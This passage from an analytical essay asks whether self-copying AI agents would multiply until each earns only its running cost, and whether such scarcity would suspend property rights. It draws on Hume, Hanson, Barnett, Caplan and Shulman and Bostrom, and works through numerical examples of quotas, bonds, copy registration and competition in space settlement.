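The lifeboat is also a difficult case for Tebble. He says that dispersed knowledge presents "no real problem" in face-to-face groups, where people can easily learn what the others need. But even if the ten passengers knew everything about one another and the food, they would still have only six rations. They would need a rule even if they were all selfless. Tebble himself retells an example in which perfectly selfless shipwreck survivors agree to divide their food because each is tempted to leave it for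 the others, and they would all starve.

His account is more useful for large populations. When grain or electricity runs short, its price rises, and strangers who know nothing about the cause start to use less. If nobody respected property, there would be no such prices, and people would lose the information prices give them when their mistakes were most likely to be fatal. This reason to keep property under severe scarcity doesn't depend on Malthus's point about effort. It might be weaker for AI agents, which could share some of what they know by copying memory. But copies that have spent a long time doing different work would not automatically know one another's needs.

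### Who keeps the rations?

So far the rations have belonged to nobody in particular. The disagreement becomes clearer if some of the passengers own them.

| View | One passenger owns all six rations | Six passengers own one each |
|---|---|---|
| Hume's suspension, if it applies | Anyone may take food, within the limits of humanity | Anyone may take food, within the limits of humanity |
| Hubin's scarcity principle | The owner must give up five | The present holdings are acceptable |
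| Right of necessity | The others may take the five spare rations, and owe repayment | The four without food may take nothing |
| Malthus in 1803 | The others may only ask | The four without food may only ask |

When six passengers own one ration each, only Hume's view permits theft. A passenger who steals a ration saves himself and kills its owner, so the theft doesn't increase the number of survivors, and a fight could easily reduce it. It is hard to see what the public gains from permitting this. Malthus's denial that the others have any claim to the food looks worst when one passenger owns everything, because the owner can let five people die to keep rations he doesn't need to survive. But the right of necessity is incomplete here, since the other nine passengers have an equal claim to the five spare rations and need a further rule to decide who gets them. Pufendorf thought that people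 in an overloaded boat should draw lots if none of them had any special right to it.

Step 5, the claim that extreme scarcity suspends justice, is therefore too strong. Scarcity can justify overriding ownership, but a rule for sharing can replace ownership, and a passenger who cheats in the draw for food has treated the others unjustly. A defender of the argument about AI agents could weaken step 5 to say that rationing replaces ownership under extreme scarcity. The conclusion would then be that very poor agents might lose exclusive control of their computing hardware, not that any agent may take another's. Hume's stronger claim remains plausible for a boat in which nobody can trust anyone else to keep to a rule, but justice would then stop as much because of the lack of trust as because of the lack of food.

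## Would AI agents multiply until each earned only its running cost?

Hume's claim about extreme scarcity matters for AI agents only if they become that poor. Steps 1 to 4 of the argument suggest they will, because somebody will keep making copies as long as another copy can pay for itself. Even the economist Bryan Caplan, one of Hanson's harshest critics, accepts this mechanism for minds that people can copy like software. It is less clear how long economic growth could postpone this poverty, or who would get the income that the agents don't.

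### The contract lawyer

Hanson's 1994 paper explains the mechanism with an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, so the copy would start with none of these. Hanson thinks the lawyer could reasonably agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living, which depends mostly on what another contract lawyer could earn.

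If wages are high enough, nobody has to give the copy anything. Suppose contract lawyers earn 100 a year and this one would find life worth living on 20. (These figures are illustrative; Hanson gives none.) A lender can pay for the copy's brain and body and take repayment out of the other 80. The copy is still glad to exist, and the lender makes a profit. The original may like the company or resent the competition, but that only raises or lowers her minimum. The copy thinks just as she does, so it would accept the same offer.

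Even if most lawyers refuse to be copied, one lawyer whose copies all agree to be copied again becomes 1,024 lawyers after ten rounds of doubling and over a million after twenty. The wage falls to near the lowest that any lawyer willing to be copied will work for. By then many of those who refused have lost their work, even though there are more contract lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of contract lawyers are copies of one person.

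Hanson describes two limits that could stop the process. The first is values, since copying would stop if almost no capable upload thought a copy worth making at the going wage. Hanson doubts that this limit would last, because each round of copying favours the people willing to make copies at the lowest wage, and lenders would seek them out as the most likely to repay. The second is subsistence, the point at which lowering a worker's standard of living any further would damage her productivity so much that she could not pay for even the lower standard.

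A company that owns a trained AI model can copy it without the consent it would need from the lawyer. It needs only a customer who will pay more than another copy costs to run, whether or not the model finds life worth living. The agents' values therefore no longer limit the number of copies, though their owners' values might.

### What the wage has to cover

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a rule for the wages of ems (emulated brains). Under that rule, each em's share of the training cost almost disappears in a large population, so the wage is the cost of the hardware plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

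Hanson expects an em's cost to be proportional to its speed, so a copy that runs half as fast costs half as much and does half the work. In *The Age of Em*, he expects ems to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting their hardware. Competition also eliminates spending on anything but work. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per working hour as one that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen, so Hanson told io9 that most em workers would be copies that end after their shift. AI agents don't need rest, so they already avoid this cost.

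The margin above cost that competition allows depends on how many suppliers there are. A single supplier can set its own price. Two equally good suppliers can each take all the work by charging slightly less than the other, until neither can go lower without making a loss. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes many more than two. He estimates that wages would end up within about a factor of four of hardware cost once a thousand humans have become ems and engineers have found a thousand useful ways to adjust their minds. He also assumes that the ems haven't organised to keep wages up.

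### A worked example

The effect of copying on wages is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose a site with a limited power supply lets L agents produce

Y = 2,000 × √L

units of output a year, and each agent costs 1 unit a year to run. Because of the square root, more agents always produce more, but each adds less than the one before. One more agent adds about 1,000 ÷ √L, which is the derivative of Y.

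| Agents | Total output | Added by one more agent | Equal share for each agent | Output minus running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 10 | 20 | 190,000 |
| 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 | 750,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, somebody owns the site and the agents live on wages. In a competitive market, the owner hires another agent whenever it would add more than its wage, so the wage settles at what the last agent adds. With 10,000 agents the wage is 10, ten times the running cost, so making another copy is profitable. With 250,000 agents the wage is 2, and copying is still profitable. It stops being profitable when the wage, 1,000 ÷ √L, falls to the running cost of 1, which happens at L = 1 million. Output is then 2,000 × 1,000 = 2 million. The agents get half of it in wages, all of which they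 need to keep running, and the owner keeps the other half as rent.

Now suppose the site is under open access, meaning that anyone may use it and nobody can keep others out. No owner is there to set a wage, so each agent takes an equal share of the output, 2,000 ÷ √L. With a million agents the share is 2. A new copy can therefore get almost 2 by moving in, although it adds only 1 to the total; the rest comes out of what the others were getting. Copying continues until 2,000 ÷ √L = 1, so √L = 2,000 and L = 4 million. Output is 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million, running costs use up all of it, and no rent remains. The extra three million agents have raised output by 2 million and cost 3 million to run, so the net loss is exactly the million that the owner used to collect. (Resources in space that belong to whoever arrives first might be close to this case.)

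An agent that lives on its wage is no better off under ownership than under open access, since it gets 1 either way. But ownership leaves a surplus, which a government could tax in a bad year or the agents themselves might own. If the million agents owned equal parts of the site, each would have an income of 2. That income would last only if new copies didn't automatically receive an equal part. If they did, copying would be profitable until there were 4 million agents again.

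The example partly reverses the seven-step argument, in which poverty puts an end to property. In the example, ending property uses up the surplus, so a population of agents that stopped respecting ownership might create the emergency that was supposed to excuse them.

One million is also only the point where copying for profit stops. Owners who simply liked having copies could spend their rent on agents that don't cover their costs. If they spent all of it, the population would reach 4 million even with ownership. Hanson thought that uploads who copied themselves for this reason would become more numerous for a while but lose out in the long run, in both wealth and numbers.

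The example also assumes that many suppliers make copies. If one company controlled all the copies, it would consider how each new one lowers what the others earn. Its revenue from L agents would be L × 1,000 ÷ √L, or 1,000 × √L, and its running costs would be L. Its profit would be greatest at 250,000 agents, each earning 2. If two companies each chose how many copies to run, taking the other's number as given, they would run 562,500 between them and charge about 1.33 for each. Ten companies would run about 900,000 and charge about 1.05. If two companies competed by cutting prices instead, the price could fall to 1, which seems to be what Hanson has in mind.

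So if one agent took over a market, a danger *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes, prices might stay above running cost. Hanson suggested a similar possibility in 1994, that families of copies might decide centrally how many to make so that they could charge enough to recover the cost of training, as software companies do. Higher prices wouldn't necessarily make the agents richer, though, because a company that owns its copies can give each one the hardware it needs and keep the rest of the income.

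### Can growth stay ahead of copying?

Suppose the site has 10,000 agents and factories supply enough hardware for that number to quadruple every year. If nothing else changes, the wage halves each year, from 10 to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and reaches the running cost during the fourth year. But if new technology also doubles the output of any given number of agents every year, the wage stays at 10 for as long as both trends last.

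Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains why they probably can't last. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means here a technology that can replace human workers in every task.) In his model,

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or anything else that investment can't increase. The exponents add up to 1, so a second Earth that was exactly like ours would double total output. But investors can't build a second Earth. If they double labour and capital while land stays the same, output less than doubles, and wages fall unless A rises enough to make up for it. The worked example is the special case where a is one half and only labour can grow.

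Barnett expects two regimes. In the first, technology is still far from its physical limits, and a larger population of humans and AIs makes more discoveries, so wages may keep rising. He thinks this could go on for many years after companies have widely deployed AGI. In the second, little is left to discover, and scarce land and energy push wages down, as they did before the Industrial Revolution. He argues that the second regime must come eventually because productivity growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

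A population 30,000 years from the Malthusian state would have little to worry about, but faster growth would reach the limits sooner. If productivity doubled every year, it would rise by the impossible factor of 10¹²⁹ in about 430 years. If it doubled every month, that would take about 36 years. The real limits must be far lower, so explosive growth probably couldn't keep agents rich for long by historical standards.

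Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. AI agents could still earn more than their running cost if that happened, so these are not the odds that agents will earn only their running cost. Suppose an hour of work pays $3, a human needs $5 an hour to survive, and an agent costs $1 an hour to run. Human wages are then too low to live on, while agents earn three times their running cost.

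Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, shows that agents could also earn only subsistence wages while the economy grows rapidly. His model assumes that builders can make machine intelligences instantly and that computer prices halve every two years. Once machines can replace human workers, economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. But the machine population grows even faster, and the wage falls as fast as computer prices do. At any moment, a machine earns just enough to pay the interest on its hardware and cover the hardware's loss of value as computers get cheaper.

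The Malthusian prediction depends on builders being able to make hardware instantly, which they can't. The resulting shortage of chips may keep agents scarce without making them rich, because it also raises the cost of renting a chip. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, describes agents as a technology that turns computing hardware into labour, so their supply depends on chip factories, electricity, water and land. Zhu argues that where an agent can fully replace a human and is equally productive, the human's wage can't stay above k × r, where k is the number of chip-hours an agent needs for an hour of work and r is the hourly price of renting a chip. At illustrative prices from 2024 and 2025, the ceiling is $2 an hour for a leading model that needs one hour on a chip rented at $2 an hour, and 10 cents for a small model that needs a twentieth of an hour. Restrepo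 (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, similarly concludes that once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources that could reproduce what a human does.

For an agent that rents its chip, k × r is its running cost. So whether agents in a boom earn more than their running cost depends on whether that cost is based on what the hardware costs to produce or what it costs to rent. They might earn many times the production cost, but if they rent, competition can keep them at subsistence throughout the boom while the owners of the chips become rich. Step 4 then doesn't require land or energy to run out first. But such agents would be poor because they own nothing, and giving each of them its own chip would solve the problem, at least until there were many more of them.

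### Caplan's criticisms

Caplan reviewed *The Age of Em* on the economics site Econlib (2016). His main economic objection was to Hanson's estimate that the em economy would double about every month. Caplan thought this had at most a one-in-a-million chance of happening, even if ems existed, because growth that fast would have to get past more and more bottlenecks, such as zoning, scarce natural resources, and any crucial job that ems did badly and slow humans had to do for them.

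Hanson based his estimate partly on 3D printers, some of which could print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, he replied to Caplan that people could have made the same objection before farming and industry each sped up growth. He agreed that regulation and other obstacles would delay the em economy, but did not agree that they were insurmountable.

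Caplan is probably right that a printer is weak evidence about a whole economy, but whether bottlenecks would protect wages depends on where they are. A shortage of chips limits the number of agents. A shortage of almost anything else leaves the agents with less useful work to do while factories keep making chips, so each agent earns less. Barnett points out that doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking, whereas the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years.

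The same applies to what the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti call "weak links", the slow tasks that hold back everything else. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously people take these bottlenecks. If Jones and Tonetti are right, the boom will be smaller than Hanson expects, but it will also do less to raise what agents earn.

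Caplan agrees that wages would be low. On Econlib he called Malthus's model a "colossal failure" for biological humans but said it would work once people could copy minds. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, he wrote that he and Hanson had come to agree almost completely that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only subsistence wages.

Caplan disagrees more about what the copies would be like. He expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" humans, who work hard, obey and want little for themselves, and to keep them as slaves. He thought this would make at least 90% of the book's details wrong, but lowered that to 80% after checking five pages. Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan* that most of the book, including the claim that fast copying pushes wages down, doesn't depend on how robot-like the dominant ems are. This seems right for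 wages, since obedient and rebellious copies run on the same hardware. Hanson also says in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he and Caplan both expect competition to select the most productive combination of people, training and working habits.

But Caplan's version would change the rest of the argument about AI agents. If humans own all the ems and ems own nothing, each em receives what it needs to run, and step 4 is rather trivially true. Step 7 then does not apply, because the ems have no property for other ems to take.

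Bill Woolsey, an Econlib reader, raised a simpler objection. He thought it irrational to build hardware just to house more free software, and asked why the ems, or the humans who owned them, would want so many ems to exist. Hanson had answered an earlier version of this question on Econlib. He said that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means things like computers, energy and cooling.

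That describes the result without quite giving anybody a motive. The worked example gives a better answer. No owner in it has to want a million agents. Each only has to see that one more copy would bring in slightly more than it costs, and ignore the effect on what other copies earn. Woolsey's objection is stronger against growth beyond the point where another copy would cover its cost, because owners would then have to value the copies themselves. Owners could also agree to stop earlier, although in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson argues that keeping wages far above the cost of making uploads would mean preventing the vast majority of them from existing.

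### Scarce and varied skills

Hanson thinks copying would remove most of the extra pay that rare abilities earn today, because it would make good workers plentiful. He infers that an em economy would have more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours does, because lawyers would no longer be so expensive.

Copying wouldn't remove all the scarcity. In 1994, Hanson wrote that a large family of copies might lack the variety of thought that creative work needs. He also thought people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with others, which takes time even for a fast mind. An agent that has spent a year with one client has information that a fresh copy of the original model lacks.

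But whoever holds that agent's memory can also copy it, so the knowledge stays scarce only if the holder restricts it. The same is true of the trained model. Zhu notes that copying a model costs nothing, and that its owner can charge a markup over the cost of computing. The work of an unusually good model could therefore sell for far more than the running cost, but most of the difference would go to the company that owns the model. The agents would receive it only if they could control their own copying.

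If the economy still needs humans for tasks that agents can't do, those humans could become more valuable as agents do more of everything else. Trammell and Korinek conclude that even after machines have fully automated production, wages may rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change. Either outcome would affect how well humans live, but agents would still have to compete with their own copies.

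### Who decides how many agents run in late 2026?

AI agents do not yet copy themselves in response to wages. Companies decide how many copies to run, and they also need their chips for research and for training new models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for each purpose. With so few large suppliers, the market may be closer to the case of two or ten companies than to Hanson's crowd of competing copies. Agents also have no income of their own, because customers pay the company that runs them.

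The supply of hardware limits what these companies can do. In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li estimated on 2 October 2026 that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once if the agents use the most advanced models, or billions if they use efficient open ones. He based this on the amount of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The first range is small compared with the world's workforce of more than three billion people, although agents can work day and night.

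These numbers could change quickly. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* points out that the number of AI chips, unlike the human population, can be doubled in a year. Epoch AI also reported in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. If the running cost in the worked example fell to a thirteenth of its original level, copying under ownership would stop at 169 million agents instead of 1 million. The number of agents would grow more slowly if real customers spent the savings on better models, as they may prefer to do.

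New chips also need electricity and a building to house them, and Zhu expects supply to respond only moderately even in the long run. For now, shortages of memory, chips and power limit the number of agents long before the world runs out of land or energy. The companies that have the hardware can keep whatever an agent's work brings in above its running cost. If competition eventually eliminated that profit, the agents would be no poorer, because the profit had gone to the companies.

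## Could the number of AI agents be held down?

Step 2 of the argument assumes that some agents or owners will keep copying for as long as it pays. But an agent might not want copies of itself, a company might run fewer than it could sell, and a government might restrict copying by law. If enough of them limited copying, the population could stop growing while incomes were still comfortable.

### Restraint by choice

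Hanson expects selection to wear down voluntary restraint among copies, and thinks the same could happen slowly among people. He mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. If a group like this started as one person in a million, it would multiply by 4.5 each generation and become a majority within ten generations, assuming everyone else had two children per couple and all the children lived as their parents did.

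This result depends heavily on the children staying. If half of them left in each generation and lived like everyone else, the group would level off at just over a third of the population. If seven out of nine left, the group wouldn't grow. Hanson thinks copying would largely prevent such departures among ems, since it passes on values far more reliably than upbringing does.

Selection favours lineages that earn the highest long-term return, because they can buy more copies. A lineage that copies the most but does so at a loss eventually falls behind. For selection to work this way, agents must differ in how willing they are to copy, pass that difference on, and end up with more or fewer copies because of it. There must also be enough rounds of copying before conditions change. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a slowdown in technology might give selection more time.

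Today's AI agents meet some of these conditions better than others. A copied model file has the same dispositions as the original, so inheritance is nearly perfect. But a newly trained model gets its dispositions from its developer, who could train away a desire to multiply even if it had become common. Assadi adds that advanced AI systems might use error correction to preserve their goals indefinitely, and that people might be able to reset any system whose goals had drifted.

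An agent's willingness to copy itself also probably doesn't affect how often it gets copied. Operators run more copies of the models that customers like, which favours agents that are useful and cheap. An agent with no interest in having copies could still be the most copied agent in the world. Holding the number down therefore depends mostly on the owners' restraint, which competition discourages because a company that turns customers away loses them to one that doesn't.

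Restraint may still benefit an individual who owns assets. Hanson thought that a person who uploaded and resisted copying could live on investments and get steadily richer while wages fell, leaving a "rich but marginalized lineage". An AI agent that owned shares in chip factories could do the same. Refusing to copy itself wouldn't raise anyone else's wage, but it would keep the agent out of poverty as long as others respected its property.

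### Quotas, bonds and taxes

Owners could also jointly limit the number of agents, like the single company in the worked example, which stops at 250,000. They would need to prevent piracy, as software firms must. Hanson imagined pirates turning one stolen copy of an upload into millions. Owners would also need to keep out newcomers and agree on prices, which the law often forbids.

A government could impose limits instead. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They think societies would quickly restrict reproduction, since otherwise a few people who couldn't support their children would bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might need a permit from a limited quota, or have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules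 would be acceptable for humans with this ability, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

How poor the agents would be depends heavily on the details of these rules. In the worked example, suppose savings earn 5% a year. A bond of 20 then yields 1 a year, which equals an agent's running cost. If the creator puts up the bond and keeps the copy's wages, it gives up 1 a year in interest, the same as paying the running cost directly. Copying therefore still continues until the wage is 1, so the bond makes each copy safer without reducing the number of copies.

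| Rule | Number of agents | Yearly income each agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Bond of 20, creator takes the wages | 1,000,000 | 1, even if wages fall |
| Bond of 40, creator takes the wages | 250,000 | 2 |
| Tax of 1 a year on each agent | 250,000 | 1 |
| 250,000 permits, rented from the government | 250,000 | 1 |
| 250,000 permits, owned by the agents | 250,000 | 2 |

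The tax and the rented permits cut the population by three quarters but leave the agents as poor as before, because the government collects what they would have gained. Hanson preferred taxing copies to forbidding them, and wanted the money to go to people who would otherwise lose from the change. He admitted that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

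Limiting the number of agents is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep them out of extreme scarcity. A bond can protect a million agents even when their labour is worth no more than their running cost, and a tax that holds the number to a quarter of a million can still leave them with nothing to spare. But bonds and permits are property, and they protect an agent only while others leave the fund alone and its investments keep paying. They might therefore help keep the rules of property from lapsing, but couldn't easily restore them afterwards.

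Limits also put a site at a disadvantage, because a site that did not limit copying would have a third more to spend on expansion each year than one that stopped at 250,000 agents.

### Sharing an income and a vote

Shulman and Bostrom think that fast reproduction would make political principles that most people accept harder to maintain. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income from taxes. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans, and can multiply quickly, the money soon runs out. An equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the lower amount a digital mind needs. Paying those who would benefit most would be worse for humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving it to the digital minds would support 120 months of life instead of one.

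Votes raise a similar problem. If digital minds had one vote each and were a large majority, they would control the government, including its transfer payments and its system of property rights. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share a single vote with them. In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023), they consider limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them. This would penalize the copies for how they were made, which they didn't choose. Bostrom and Shulman accept that such copies could have the same moral status as other minds, but think practical reasons might justify the unequal treatment.

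A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed a simpler rule, under which the law would treat each family of copies as one citizen. The family would get one vote and one basic income however large it was, and would have to support its own members, so a family that copied carelessly would mainly impoverish itself.

Other commenters noted that copies change as they gain experience, so after some years a member may have little in common with the rest of its family and want to leave. If leaving were impossible, members could be trapped with relatives who might shut them down, but if it were easy, families could split to gain votes and incomes. To limit splitting, the proposer suggested a yearly quota of new families tied to economic growth. Another reply was that most individuals will belong to families that choose to be large, so the typical agent could be poor even if every family had the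 same income. Since Hume's exception concerns the greater number, it might apply to the agents even when most families were comfortable.

### Finding the unregistered copies

All these rules require someone to know how many copies exist. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which each new copy must be registered. Because agents can copy themselves too quickly for anyone to review each copy, people would write the rules on copying in advance. Software attached to each registered agent would block its dealings on behalf of an unregistered copy, and the legally responsible person or company could be liable for what such a copy did. Registered agents could also be required to report any unregistered agents they met.

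*Law at the Speed of AI* concedes that registration couldn't stop someone from copying an open-weight model, one whose trained numbers are publicly available, onto hardware outside the system. The register would reduce what the copy could get from registered agents. That may be enough to control copying for profit, since a copy that can't find customers or sign contracts earns little. It would do less against owners who want copies for their own use, or who can trade with one another outside the register.

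Bostrom and Shulman would go further and let society monitor privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and then delete its memories of everything else. They want this partly to protect the minds running on these computers, because a company that creates minds for profit may not sympathize with them as a parent would with a child. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also suggests minimum standards for the kinds of minds that people may create, though such standards needn't limit how many minds they create.

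Large populations of AI agents may be easier to find than single copies. Someone could carry a trained model out of a building on a storage drive, but a million running agents need many chips and a lot of electricity. Authorities might therefore do better to count hardware than copies. Limiting the number of agents this way would become harder if the same hardware could run more of them every year, and the falling price of AI performance suggests that it can.

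### Competition between places

Even perfect control of copying in one country wouldn't stop copying in others. In 1994, Hanson predicted that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban on uploading would only delay it until another country went ahead. He also thought delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal, because cheaper computers would give the first uploads a bigger advantage over those who came later.

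If a permissive site and a restrictive one, like those in the worked example, both invest their surplus, the restrictive site falls further behind each year, and the permissive site may eventually be able to conquer it. Bostrom and Shulman think the gap could become enormous if only one society could reach unclaimed resources, especially in space. The permissive society could put off any attack until it had grown too strong to resist.

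But a country with fewer agents isn't always weaker. In the example, the restrictive site has three times as much surplus per agent, and it would have an advantage wherever expensive, well-equipped agents mattered more than numbers. Its unspent rent is smaller only because the example counts only output. If crowding made agents less reliable or more likely to steal, the permissive site might lose some of its lead. Hanson's prediction holds only if copying adds to a country's power despite these drawbacks, which is plausible but doesn't follow from copying being profitable for each owner.

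Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land could feed more of them. Over thousands of years, they drove out or absorbed nearly everyone else. Nobody at the time could have organised a worldwide decision to remain hunter-gatherers.

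Nick Bostrom argued in his essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that in some circumstances only a globally coordinated policy could stop competition from eliminating the kinds of beings people care about. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), as *Superintelligence 18* summarises it, describes humans living meagrely on savings or state support while competition shapes the machine minds. Owners might find it convenient to make a mind for one task and then shut it down. Minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to outside services, and might eventually not be conscious at all if consciousness didn't help them earn, which would leave a highly productive civilisation with nobody in it to benefit.

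According to the online discussion, poverty among humans is not especially likely, because people with some capital should do well if nobody takes it and they don't multiply too fast themselves. This seems right for people with capital, but minds without it would still be in whatever condition competition produces.

### Three ways out

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, let a civilisation choose its future despite competition:

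- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread.
- Separate powers could coordinate strongly enough to enforce a ban together.
- Defence could be so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors.

Each condition makes choice possible but doesn't guarantee that the number of agents will be held down. A world government might permit unlimited copying, or it might collapse after a million years and leave competition to shape the remaining billions of years.

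Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, as an example of coordination without a government. In the 1970s, they limited the number of fishing licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each licensed boat drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. A quota on copies of AI agents would be a similar arrangement. But a fisher notices at once when another boat takes their spot, while a country could run too many agents in a secure building for years before anyone noticed.

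Technology could help countries enforce a treaty. They could put large sums in escrow, to be forfeited if they cheat, or jointly build enforcement machines. But such machines are difficult to inspect. In a 2015 programming contest, competitors had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to expert readers but secretly gave false results. The winning program would have let a country get credit for dismantling fake weapons. Assadi also doubts that advanced AI agents could easily prove their intentions by showing each other their code, since the workings of a large neural network may be about as hard to read as those of a brain.

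The third condition has a precedent on the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach the islands. If defence became that strong again, a society could restrict copying without worrying that its neighbours would outgrow it. It might compete hard at first and restrict copying once it was safe, although by then competition might have changed what its members wanted.

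Assadi turns the three conditions into a minimum estimate:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Someone who puts each of these factors at one half should think an evolutionary future at least 12.5% likely. An estimate below 1% would require the factors to average about 0.22, so she would have to be nearly 80% confident of each condition even after the earlier ones had failed. The formula assumes that competition is certain to win when all three conditions are absent, and that humanity survives long enough for this to happen. The estimate also includes unchosen futures in which most agents are not poor.

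The remedies have dangers of their own. A world government might become a permanent tyranny, and Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a totalitarian state with no outside rivals could stagnate without falling behind. Assadi thinks promoting agreements between countries may be safer than promoting a world government. He also suspects the problem may be hard to solve deliberately, because today's decisions may have little lasting influence if competition determines the future.

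Whether numbers can be held down in the next few decades depends mainly on who controls the hardware. As long as a few companies own most of the advanced chips, governments can identify the main copiers, and selection among the agents has little effect. Step 2 becomes much harder to resist if capable models are freely available and small operators can run large populations undetected. Over centuries, the more important assumption is that rival powers remain and that copying makes them stronger. If either part is false, a society could keep its agents few or well supplied with resources for as long as it wanted.

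## What happens where no one can enforce ownership?

Unclaimed resources in space would not reliably keep AI agents out of poverty, because copies can multiply faster than settlers can reach new solar systems. If settlers spread out evenly in all directions, they occupy a sphere whose volume grows at a yearly rate of three times their speed divided by its radius. Even at the speed of light, a sphere with a radius of 150 light-years grows by only 2% a year, and a larger one grows more slowly. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) uses the term "light cage limit" for the point at which a growing population would need to spread at the speed of light to keep up. A human population growing at about 1% a year would reach this limit 70 to 100 parsecs (roughly 230 to 330 light-years) from home. Agents that doubled in number every year would reach it just over four light-years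 away, about as far as the nearest star.

Expanding into space wouldn't keep a fast-copying population above subsistence for long, and it would put agents beyond the reach of any owner or government. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson worked out how settlers would behave there if they competed for long enough.

### Seeds and oases

Hanson treats space as a desert with a few "oases", such as stars. A settler sends a "seed" to an oasis, where it builds a colony from whatever it finds. The colony later launches seeds of its own. The model depends on how fast seeds travel and multiply, so they could carry AI agents, ems or something else.

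Hanson assumes that the first seed to land at an oasis gets it, because he thinks nobody could enforce a claim to one that nobody has reached, especially against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Suppose a government on Earth reserves a star 100 light-years away, and a settler lands there anyway. Light from the landing takes 100 years to reach Earth. A police ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light then takes another 111 years to arrive, so the settler has 211 years to build defences.

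The model also assumes that settlers want different things, that no authority controls them, and that technology has stopped improving. Under these assumptions, the fastest settlers take the good oases before slower ones arrive. After many generations, nearly everyone at the front descends from settlers who did whatever moved them forward fastest, even if most of the original settlers would have preferred to stop and enjoy what they had.

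### Why only one seed succeeds

Hanson measures a colony's success by generational growth, G, the number of its seeds that it can expect to survive the flight to the next oasis:

G = R ÷ (C × A)

Here R is the resources the colony has left once it has its launching equipment, C is the resources needed for one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive on average. The colony therefore launches R ÷ C seeds. At the very front, every oasis ahead is empty, so each surviving seed starts a colony.

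Suppose a colony spends 100 years building up a million units of resources and then launches 10,000 seeds at 100 units each. The seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still intact fail every 10 light-years. The colony can choose how far to send them. (These numbers are invented.)

| Length of flight | Seeds launched per survivor (A) | Survivors per colony (G) | Years per generation | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
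|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 light-years | 32 | 312 | 200 | 25% |
| 100 light-years | 1,024 | 10 | 300 | 33% |
| 133 light-years | about 10,000 | 1 | 366 | 36% |

Longer flights mean fewer stops, so the lineage advances faster. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) uses the same formula for the speed of a settlement front, dividing the distance of each flight by the sum of the flight time and the time needed to launch the next probe.

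The lineage that makes short flights has 312 surviving seeds per colony, but other settlers soon take the oases ahead of it. The lineage that flies 133 light-years reaches those oases first, although it only just replaces itself. A lineage that flew 150 light-years would move even faster, but it would die out because each colony would have only about 0.3 surviving seeds.

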